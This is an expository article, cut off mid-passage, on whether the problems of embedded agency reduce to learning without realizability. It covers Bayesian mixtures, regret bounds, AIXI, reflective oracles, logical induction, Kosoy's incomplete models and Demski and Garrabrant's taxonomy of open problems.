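# Whether the problems of embedded agency reduce to learning theory without realizability

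## Agents, hypotheses, and what is lost when the truth is not among them

Embedded agency is the theory of agents that are physical parts of the environments they model and act on, as every real agent is, whether a person, a robot or a program on a server. The standard theory of rational action instead describes an agent that stands outside its environment and can consider every possible version of it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey first published in 2018 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argued that this theory fails for embedded agents in several areas, from making choices to building trustworthy successors. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Haifa, holds that much of the trouble has one source. A learner starts from a set of hypotheses about its environment, and for an embedded agent that set does not contain the truth.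 In an interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that nearly all theoretical work on learning agents assumes that it does. Her remedy is a kind of hypothesis that describes the world only in part, together with proofs that an agent can learn to act well on such hypotheses. Judging whether embedded agency reduces to this problem requires knowing exactly what fails when the truth is missing, which a few definitions from learning theory are enough to explain.

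### Learning by acting

Reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error, supplies the usual model of an agent. At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h$ is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each next action for every history. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each next percept for every history and action. For a gambler facing three unfamiliar slot machines, the actions are pulls of the three levers, the reward is the payout, and the environment is whatever mechanism sets the odds.

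The gambler does not know the odds. Bayesian theory represents this ignorance by a hypothesis class $\mathcal{M}$, the set of possible environments that the learner considers, and a prior $w$, which assigns each member $\nu$ a positive weight $w(\nu)$ so that the weights sum to 1. The learner predicts with the weighted average of all its hypotheses, which theorists call the mixture:

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

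Here $\nu(h)$ is the probability of the percepts in $h$ under hypothesis $\nu$, given the actions in $h$. After the history $h$, Bayes's rule changes the weights to

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

so a hypothesis gains weight when the percepts were more probable under it than under the mixture. No class can include everything. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, traces this to the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, which rule out a learner that does well whatever the world is like.

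Realizability is the assumption that the true environment, $\mu$, is in the class and has positive prior weight, $w(\mu) > 0$. When it fails, the setting is non-realizable, and statisticians call the prior misspecified. Under realizability, the merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities, but only for the policy the learner follows. The learner may stay wrong forever about actions it never takes, so accurate prediction does not guarantee good action.

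The usual measure of action is regret: the reward that a benchmark policy would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned. With the best policy for the true environment as the benchmark, the regret of a policy $\pi$ after $T$ steps is

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

A regret bound is a proof that $R_T(\pi,\mu) \le f(T)$ for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$. If $f$ grows more slowly than $T$, the bound shows that the agent learns. For example, if $f(T)=\sqrt{T}$, the agent loses at most 100 units of reward over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and at most 0.001 per step over a million steps. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, cites a typical bound for environments in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and action. With $S$ states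 and $A$ actions, the regret after $t$ steps is at most of the order of $dS\sqrt{At}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the average number of steps needed to get from one state to any other. The bound requires $d$ to be finite, which excludes environments with traps, where the agent can make mistakes it can never undo.

A regret bound holds for each environment in the class separately. Bayesian optimality is weaker, since it concerns only the average over the prior. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a status report on her research programme, Kosoy (2023) argues that this difference matters because we live in one universe, and a good average over an ensemble gives no reason to expect a good result in this one.

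### Dualistic and embedded agents

The purest specimen of the standard theory is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. Its hypothesis class contains all computable environments, that is, every world that a computer program could simulate. If $m$ is the last step, its action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

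The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $q$ ranges over the programs that turn the given actions into the given percepts. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima describe how the agent plans backwards from the last step. It finds the best final action for each possible history, averages over the percepts that might precede that action, finds the best action before those percepts, and so on back to the present.

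According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that, by construction, no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. AIXI can still do poorly in particular environments, and how poorly depends on the prior. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier result that a sufficiently bad prior can keep a Bayesian agent following any policy that yields some reward, however inferior, because the agent never explores enough to discover a better one.

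AIXI is also the standard example of a dualistic agent, one that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, and Demski and Garrabrant build their account on the same image. Their player, Alexei, sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and never has to think about himself.

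Emmy, unlike Alexei, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clean boundary across which inputs and outputs pass, and she is smaller than her environment. She can reason about herself and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Alexei's world is a function from button presses to pictures, and he looks for the input with the best output. Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world that contains her, so it is unclear what it would mean to compare it with actions she does not take. She also cannot store an exact hypothesis, because a fully detailed model of her world would include a fully detailed model of her, which would have to be as large as she is.

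AIXI avoids this difficulty only because it is uncomputable, while every environment in its class is computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is no longer in the first one's class. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) state more generally that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment.

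The most direct repair would be to let one universal mixture over computable sequences predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts, since for an embedded agent both are events in the same world. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this variant, which is non-realizable because the agent producing the actions is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class. They proved that even when each percept simply copies the action before it, there is a sequence of actions for which the mixture never settles on this rule. An adversary chooses the actions in their proof, and they do not know whether the agent itself would ever generate such a sequence. A standard correction that turns the mixture into a proper probability distribution removes the failure for deterministic environments, but they doubt that it helps with random ones.

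The gap is wider still for agents with ordinary computing power. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that any family of models that includes an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, if only because the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. A reader of Gelb's article objected that a learner may not need to simulate its hypotheses. In the reader's example, an unknown machine assigns a number to any network of points and lines. On one hypothesis the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and on the other it is the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both numbers are infeasible to compute in general for large networks, but a learner who can choose the network needs only one query. If all $n$ points are joined, the answer is $n$ under the first hypothesis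 and 1 under the second. Kosoy granted the point but thought it mostly immaterial outside contrived cases. For the real world, she finds it extremely implausible that any class of hypotheses could be written down, be feasible to learn, and contain an exact description of the universe. She does not prove this, but the reader's example does not count against it, because there the learner's designer already knew that one of the two hypotheses was true.

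### Two coins and an alternating sequence

A small example shows what a Bayesian learner does when every hypothesis is false. The hypothesis class contains two coins. One lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and each has prior weight one half. The true sequence alternates between heads and tails forever, starting with heads.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After the first head the odds are 9 to 1, so the learner assigns weight 0.9 to that coin and gives the next toss a probability of heads of

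$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The next toss is a tail. The odds return to 1 to 1, the weights to one half, and the cycle starts again.

| Toss | Weight on the heads-heavy coin before the toss | Probability of heads | Outcome | Probability the learner gave to that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | heads | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.82 | tails | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | heads | 0.5 |
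| 4 | 0.9 | 0.82 | tails | 0.18 |

More data cannot help the learner, because its odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, and that surplus keeps alternating between 1 and 0. On the thousandth toss, as on the second, the learner gives heads a probability of 0.82, and every time it does so the coin lands tails. A person would spot the alternating pattern in a dozen tosses, but no hypothesis in the learner's class describes it, and Bayes's rule only moves weight among hypotheses already in the class.

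A wider class fixes this particular case. Gelb considers a learner that starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. Its probability of heads after $n$ tosses with $s$ heads is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule. On the alternating sequence, this probability converges to one half, the best any single coin can do. Gelb then changes the sequence to one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling the block length each time. At the end of each block, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear in the next block. Each correction takes longer than the last, and the estimate never converges.

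### Why predictions keep a guarantee and actions lose it

Bayesian prediction does retain one guarantee without realizability. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, so it can never be smaller than any one of them: $\xi(h) \ge w(\nu)\,\nu(h)$ for every hypothesis $\nu$ and every history $h$. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log \xi(h) \;\le\; -\log \nu(h) + \log \frac{1}{w(\nu)}$$

The quantity $-\log \xi(h)$ is the learner's total logarithmic loss, a penalty that is large when the learner gave a low probability to what then happened. Over any length of time, the learner's loss exceeds that of each hypothesis by no more than a constant that the prior fixes in advance. The derivation assumes nothing about where the history came from. Demski and Garrabrant describe the hypotheses as experts whom the learner trusts to varying degrees, and say that before the learner's loss exceeds an expert's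 by more than that constant, it is already copying the expert exactly. For AIXI's prior the experts include every computable predictor, and they conclude that AIXI, as a predictor, should not be described as assuming that the world is computable.

The bound holds for the two coins. Each pair of tosses multiplies the learner's probability for the sequence by 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, and each coin's by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After 100 tosses, the learner and both coins have each lost about 174 bits. A fair coin would have lost 100 bits and the alternating rule none, but neither is in the class. The bound only limits how much worse the learner does than the best hypothesis in its class, so it allows this loss.

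Even this weak guarantee does not carry over to rewards. Suppose the learner guesses each toss, gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess, and starts with a prior of 0.49 on the heads-heavy coin and 0.51 on the tails-heavy one. Before the first toss the probability of heads is 0.492, so the learner guesses tails, and heads comes up. Now the probability of heads is about 0.82, so it guesses heads, and tails comes up. The weights return to 0.49 and 0.51, so if the tosses keep alternating, the learner is wrong every time. Always guessing heads, which is the best policy under one of the learner's own hypotheses, would be right half the time. The learner's regret against that policy is therefore $T/2$ after $T$ tosses, even though its logarithmic loss never exceeds that of either coin by more than about one bit.

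In this game the guesses do not affect the coins. When actions affect what happens next, the inequality covers even less, because it compares only the probabilities that different hypotheses assigned to the history that occurred. It does not cover the percepts that the agent would have received by following a different policy.

The known optimality results for AIXI's actions accordingly assume realizability, as Demski and Garrabrant note. In one, AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment really is drawn from its prior, which nearly restates AIXI's definition. In the other, Leike and colleagues studied an agent that uses Thompson sampling. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a long stretch, and then draws again. They proved that the expected gap between the value of this policy and the best possible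 value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, and that regret grows more slowly than time if the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes. The proof requires that the true environment's weight almost surely does not sink to zero, but an environment outside the class has zero weight from the start.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, it is unknown whether AIXI acts well without realizability. They add that the weights can oscillate forever, estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, and the learner may fail to identify hidden variables or causal structure. They worry less about uncomputable physics than about AIXI's definition of rationality, which applies only to an agent far larger than the world it learns about and so does not cover Emmy.

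Learning theorists usually handle non-realizability with agnostic learning, which makes no assumption about the environment and judges the learner against the best strategy in a fixed class. This works well in the coin-guessing game, where the class contains only "always heads" and "always tails". For richer problems, Kosoy and Pathak report mostly negative results. Agnostic learning from labelled examples is often computationally intractable where the realizable version is easy, and agnostic reinforcement learning usually requires too much data to be practical. Appel and Kosoy discuss another relaxation, which tolerates a constant loss per step proportional to the distance between the true environment and the class. It typically needs a model that is approximately right everywhere, but realistic approximations tend to fail outside particular regions. Kosoy's proposal still requires some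 hypothesis to be true, but makes this easier to satisfy by allowing hypotheses that leave part of the environment unspecified. In the coin game, one such hypothesis could be just that a tail follows every head, which is true of the alternating sequence.

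## From 2015: constructions that let an agent model a world containing its equals

Realizability is hardest to keep when the environment contains another learner as capable as the agent. Suppose two players play a repeated game. Neither knows the other's strategy, so each starts with a class of strategies the opponent might follow and learns by Bayes's rule. For the first player's problem to be realizable, her class must contain the second player's strategy. But his strategy consists of learning about her from a class of his own, which must contain her strategy in turn. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players follow. Leike states the grain of truth problem as finding a large class of strategies that contains the Bayesian learners for that same class.

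Game theorists want such a class because of a theorem that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993. If every player of an infinitely repeated game has a grain of truth and maximises expected reward, the players converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing only their own strategy.

Small classes with this property exist. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class contains, for each round $t$, the strategy of cooperating until round $t$ or until the opponent defects, and defecting ever after. It also contains the strategy of never defecting first. A Bayesian player with a prior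 over this class cooperates until the opponent seems likely enough to defect in the round after next, and then defects for good. That behaviour is in the class, whatever the prior. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response to the enlarged class falls outside it. This is usual, because a Bayesian learner tends to need more power than anything in its class. Nachbar, and later Foster and Young, proved that no such class can have all of several desirable properties.

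Matching pennies, a simpler game, shows where the contradiction comes from. Each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If each could compute the other's move in advance, the first would copy the second's move and the second would play the opposite of the first's, but no pair of moves satisfies both conditions.

### Oracles that may toss a coin

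Benya Fallenstein and colleagues at MIRI described a way out in 2015. A reflective oracle is a device that programs can query. A query consists of a program $T$ that may toss coins, an input $x$ and a rational number $p$, and it asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability above $p$. The difficulty is that $T$ may itself query the oracle, even about $T$. Let $\lambda_T^O(1\mid x)$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 when it runs with oracle $O$, and let $O(T,x,p)$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

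$$\lambda_T^O(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad \lambda_T^O(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

If the probability equals $p$ exactly, neither condition applies and the oracle may return either answer or choose between them at random. The same is true of some queries about programs that may never halt.

This freedom removes the contradiction in matching pennies. Let $q$ be the probability that the second player shows heads. The first player wins with probability $q$ by showing heads and $1-q$ by showing tails, so she asks the oracle whether his program outputs heads with a probability above one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes. He asks the same question about her program and shows tails if the answer is yes. If $q$ is above one half, the oracle must answer yes to her, so she is certain to show heads. It must then answer yes to him, so he is certain to show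 tails, and $q$ is zero. If $q$ is below one half, the same steps make it 1. The only consistent value is one half, where the oracle is free to randomise, and it must answer each player with a fair coin toss to keep both at one half. Each player then shows heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Leike and colleagues turned this into a general construction. They fixed a reflective oracle and took as their class every environment that a program with access to it can simulate, with the oracle filling in the missing probabilities where a program fails to halt. The class includes all computable environments. They proved that the Bayesian mixture over the class belongs to it, and that every environment in it has an optimal policy that a program with the oracle can follow. To choose between two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with optimal values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$,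 such a program asks the oracle whether a second program, built to output 1 with probability

$$\frac{V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1}{2}$$

does so more than half the time. The answer is certain when one action is better, and may be random when they tie. A Bayesian agent over this class is therefore a member of the class, and an environment that contains several such agents is one that each of them can consider. This restores realizability by giving environments the same power as the agents in them.

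The oracle is not computable, but Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which means an ordinary program can produce guesses at all its answers that eventually converge, although nobody can tell how close a given guess is. At stage $k$ their program assigns answers to the first $k$ queries, to a precision of $2^{-k}$, and runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps to check that the answers are consistent. If the check fails for every extension of the current answers, the program backtracks. It has only finitely many options at each stage and never runs out of consistent ones, so it revises each answer finitely often. A reflective oracle cannot decide which programs halt, because randomising destroys the information it would need.

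The guarantees depend on what the agents already know. If the multi-agent environment is computable and known, there are optimal policies for all the agents that are best responses to one another. If Bayesian agents know which repeated game they are playing and that their opponents are also Bayesian, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. If they do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. In one example, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always shows heads and wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win every round by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Both players are Bayesian and have a grain of truth, but their priors give high probability to earning nothing ever again after any deviation, so neither finds out that deviating is safe. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this,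 and in any computable environment the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response tends to 1.

Kosoy's objection to reflective oracles is that all the agents must share the same one. The definition admits many oracles, and they can disagree. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each wants to keep to the side the other will choose. If each asks an oracle which side the other is more likely to choose and then chooses that side, an oracle that sends both left is consistent, and so is one that sends both right. If the drivers consult different oracles, they can collide even though each oracle is consistent. Leike and colleagues define their class relative to one fixed oracle, and a program that consults a different one need not belong to the class. Agents built by different people have no evident reason to share an oracle, and neither do animals or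 the weather. Realizability then depends on an assumption about everyone else's internal workings.

### Universal agents that predict their own actions

Cole Wyeth and co-authors extended the construction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The paper shows that Bayesian players with beliefs over the strategies computable with a reflective oracle converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. This is surprising for games like matching pennies, whose equilibrium requires randomising, because Bayesian theory doesn't require players to randomise. For unknown games, the proof includes the Thompson-sampling versions of the Bayes-optimal strategies in the class, so every player has a grain of truth about the others. The construction still assumes that the players share an oracle.

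Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that needs no oracle and uses one universal mixture to predict both actions and percepts. They show that it lacks the loss bound that ordinary Bayesian mixtures have. On some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls to zero, while the simple hypothesis that each percept copies the last action gives them probability 1. This happens because joint AIXI's weights reflect how well each hypothesis predicted the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

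Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Unlike joint AIXI, this agent selects its actions by a process that its own class contains, so its problem is realizable. Another advantage is that the oracle is limit-computable, which yields an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for a provisional answer. Nobody has shown this for AIXI itself. But they see a serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself. They are also unconvinced by a more radical model from Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they doubt its use as a theory of intelligence.

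In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google base their theory on self-prediction. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a universe, which determines the agent's behaviour along with everything else, so by learning, the agent resolves uncertainty about both itself and its surroundings. The first part of the theory assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the real universe is in the agent's hypothesis class, and works out how such agents behave. The second part uses reflective oracles to construct a class that satisfies this assumption and includes all computable universes. This again restores realizability by means of a reflective oracle, so Kosoy's objection applies here too.

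Self-prediction changes what the agent expects from others. Two agents are functionally similar if the policy of one carries information about the policy of the other, as when both are copies of the same AI model. Suppose two such copies play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that treats its choice as an independent intervention defects, because defecting gains it 2 if the copy cooperates and 1 if the copy defects. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about the copy compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses already favours treating the choice as evidence. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the same program describes both.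 They prove that under a universal simplicity prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

Their main theorem on behaviour is that agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response according to its own beliefs about the universe. The equilibrium is subjective because a grain of truth makes an agent's predictions accurate about what happens, but its estimates of what would have happened after an action it never takes still depend on its beliefs. The theorem does not guarantee convergence to an embedded equilibrium, a separate concept that requires the agents to respond to the similarities that really hold between them.

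### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

All these agents have unlimited time to think. A real agent also has to form beliefs about computations that it has no time to run, including those of other agents. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call uncertainty about such computations logical uncertainty. Someone may know exactly which algorithm a computer runs but not know its output, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is even. They could find out by thinking more, without observing the outside world. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it requires at least as much confidence in every consequence of a statement as in the statement itself. Anyone certain that 1+1=2 would have to be certain of every theorem of arithmetic.

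Their solution treats probabilities as prices. On day $n$, a share in the sentence $\phi$ costs $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, and it is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes a growing list $D_n$ of proved sentences. A trader is a rule that places buy and sell orders each day, depending continuously on the prices so far, and it is efficient if the time needed to produce the day's orders grows only polynomially with $n$. Let $T_i(\mathbb{P})$ be the trades on day $i$, and let $\mathbb{W}$ range over the assignments of truth and falsehood that are consistent with what $D_n$ has published. The trader exploits the market if the set of possible values of its holdings,

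$$\Big\{\mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i(\mathbb{P})\Big) : n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W}\text{ consistent with }D_n\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a finite sum and can gain without end. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. For instance, if the price of "1+1=2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its losses could never exceed what it spent before the proof appeared, and after that it would gain 50 cents every day.

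Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and combines them into one large trader that includes more of them every day. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices exist because the traders' orders vary continuously with prices. They exist even for a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, which everyone should buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling would leave no price at which the market could settle, but a trader whose orders vary continuously must pass through a point at which it does neither. This intermediate price makes a solution possible, as the coin toss does in matching pennies.

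Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone. If an efficient program generates an endless list of theorems $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ converges to 1, however long the proofs take. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. For large $n$, the market on day $n$ gives a probability near 1 to the claim that input $n$ produces one of these outputs, long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Ramanujan's conjectures after verifying enough of them, before the next one is proved. If the late digits of $\pi$ are unpredictable, the market's probability that a given one is a 7 settles near 10 percent. The market also develops accurate beliefs about its own prices.

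Logical induction gives up realizability. It requires the deductive process to be computable, but it does not assume that any trader has found the true pattern of theorems. The guarantee compares the market with all efficient traders, much as the loss bound for a Bayesian mixture compares it with every hypothesis in its class. In return, the guarantee concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can compute, for any given theorem, a day by which its price will have risen for good above, for example, 99 cents. If one existed, a computer could decide which sentences have proofs, which is impossible. Unlike a regret bound, which limits the loss over any given number of steps, the criterion guarantees nothing about any fixed number of days. The algorithm also wastes resources and makes no decisions, as its inventors acknowledge, and Kosoy has criticised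 it as a foundation for agents.

### Hypotheses that stay partial

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses a market of traders to predict observations rather than logical sentences. It builds on the fact that a trader who notices one regularity can profit from it without having an opinion on anything else. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For example, the hypothesis that a tail follows every head becomes the set of all distributions under which this is certain. Some of these distributions alternate heads and tails forever, some produce only tails, and in others an adversary picks what follows each tail.

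Her main theorem starts from any countable collection $\mathcal{H}$ of incomplete models. There is a forecaster $F$ such that, whenever the true distribution $\mu$ belongs to a model $M$ in the collection,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\big(F_n(x_{:n}),\,M_n(x_{:n})\big)=0$$

with probability 1. Here $x_{:n}$ is the sequence of the first $n$ observations, $F_n$ is the forecast after seeing them, $M_n$ is what the model still allows after them, and $d_n$ is a distance between forecasts that gives most importance to the near future. Several models may be true at once, and the forecast converges to each of them. Kosoy calls the setting partially realizable. Some model in the collection must be true, but an adversary may choose $\mu$ freely within it, and may even react to the forecasts. The forecaster can therefore live in a world with agents more powerful than itself, provided that the world has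 some regularities that its models describe.

The proof again uses gamblers who bet against the forecaster at its own odds. Suppose that after a head, the forecaster gives a tail a probability of $1-d$. A gambler who believes that a tail always follows a head can buy $d$ tickets that pay 1 each if a tail comes up. They cost $d(1-d)$ and pay $d$, for a profit of $d^2$. The learner with two coins from the earlier example would have $d = 0.82$ after every head, so the gambler would win about 0.67 each time, forever. Kosoy's forecaster chooses forecasts at which all the gamblers together make no net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. The sum of the $d^2$ must then stay finite, so $d$ shrinks to zero. The proof for general convex sets is more technical but uses the same idea. For example, a model might require only that each of three possible observations has a probability of at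 least 0.1, which covers any process seen through a sensor that reports a random value 30 percent of the time. A gambler can still find a profitable bet whenever the forecast violates this requirement.

Because it is so general, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy did not analyse how much computation the forecaster needs. The theorem also covers only prediction. Infra-Bayesianism, from 2020, set out to build a theory of action from sets of distributions, which its "infradistributions" generalise.

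Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a fellowship project that Wyeth co-supervised, has since joined incomplete models to reflective oracles. Her predictor is a universal mixture over everything that a program with a reflective oracle can generate. The models are narrower than Kosoy's: computable lower and upper bounds, $l$ and $u$, on the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the predictor's probability at step $t$ to the permitted interval, which is zero when the probability lies inside it. For every distribution $\mu$ that respects the bounds, computable or not,

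$$2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\Big] \le \big(K(l,u)+C\big)\ln 2$$

where $K(l,u)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds and $C$ is a constant. If $K(l,u)+C$ were 50 bits, the predictor would miss the interval by more than 0.1 on at most about 1,700 occasions on average, over the whole infinite sequence.

Kusum's proof defines a rival that copies the predictor's own forecast but moves it to the nearest end of the interval whenever it falls outside. Because programs can consult the predictor through the oracle, the rival is itself a hypothesis in the predictor's class, so the predictor's loss can exceed the rival's by at most a constant. Ordinary universal induction lacks this property, and Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that it can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the one before. The same problem causes joint AIXI's failure. Kusum's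 predictor learns that rule even if an adversary picks all the other bits. Unlike Kosoy's theorem, hers gives the amount of error to expect, but it holds only for bounds on the next observation or on a fixed number of observations, and its predictor still needs a reflective oracle.

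## The 2018 case that embedded agents need new foundations

Demski and Garrabrant list more than twenty problems of embedded agency, one of which is learning when the learner's hypotheses omit the truth. They sort the problems into four groups, one for each way in which Emmy, their embedded agent, differs from the dualistic Alexei. Emmy has no clean input and output channels, so it is unclear what choosing an action means, and this is the subject of decision theory. She is smaller than her world, so she needs embedded world-models, which leave most of that world out. She can improve herself, so she must ensure that a successor or later self still serves the original goals, which they call robust delegation. She is made of parts, so she must keep them from working against each other, which they call subsystem alignment.

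| Group | Problem | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Action counterfactuals | What would follow from an action that the agent does not take? |
| | Logical counterfactuals | What would follow from it if the agent can prove that it will act otherwise? |
| | Newcomblike problems | How should an agent choose when its environment contains copies or good predictors of it? |
| | Observation counterfactuals | Should its choice depend on what it would have done after seeing something else? |
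| | Logical updatelessness | How can it commit to a policy while still unsure of logical facts? |
| | Extortion and coordination | How should it handle threats, and how can agents that reason about each other cooperate? |
| Embedded world-models | Realizability, or grain of truth | How can it learn when none of its hypotheses is true? |
| | Logical uncertainty | How likely is a statement that it has had no time to prove? |
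| | High-level and multi-level models | How does a model made of tables and chairs fit with one made of atoms? |
| | Ontological crises | What becomes of a goal when a better model lacks the things the goal is about? |
| | Naturalized induction | How can it learn a model of the world that includes itself? |
| | Anthropic reasoning | How should it reason about the number of copies of itself? |
| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection | How can it trust a more capable agent whose actions it cannot predict? |
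| | Tiling | How can it make sure that its later selves keep its goals? |
| | Goodhart's law | How can it optimise a measure without breaking the link between measure and goal? |
| | Value loading | How can a successor learn goals that its maker cannot state? |
| | Corrigibility | Why would a successor let its maker correct it? |
| | Informed oversight | How can a weaker agent check a stronger one's work? |
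| Subsystem alignment | Benign induction | How can it make predictions without creating hostile reasoners inside itself? |
| | Benign optimization | How can it search for solutions without creating them? |
| | Transparency | How can it see what its own parts are doing? |
| | Mesa-optimizers | If a search turns up something that itself optimises, what will that thing's goals be? |

### Choosing between five dollars and ten

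The decision problems start from a choice that people find trivial, between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent choosing cares only about money. It knows its own program and that of its small universe, which pays out whatever bill it takes. It searches for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5 I get $x$, and if I take the 10 I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though it seems that no such proof should exist.

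The cause is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Writing $\Box X$ for "$X$ is provable", it states that

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

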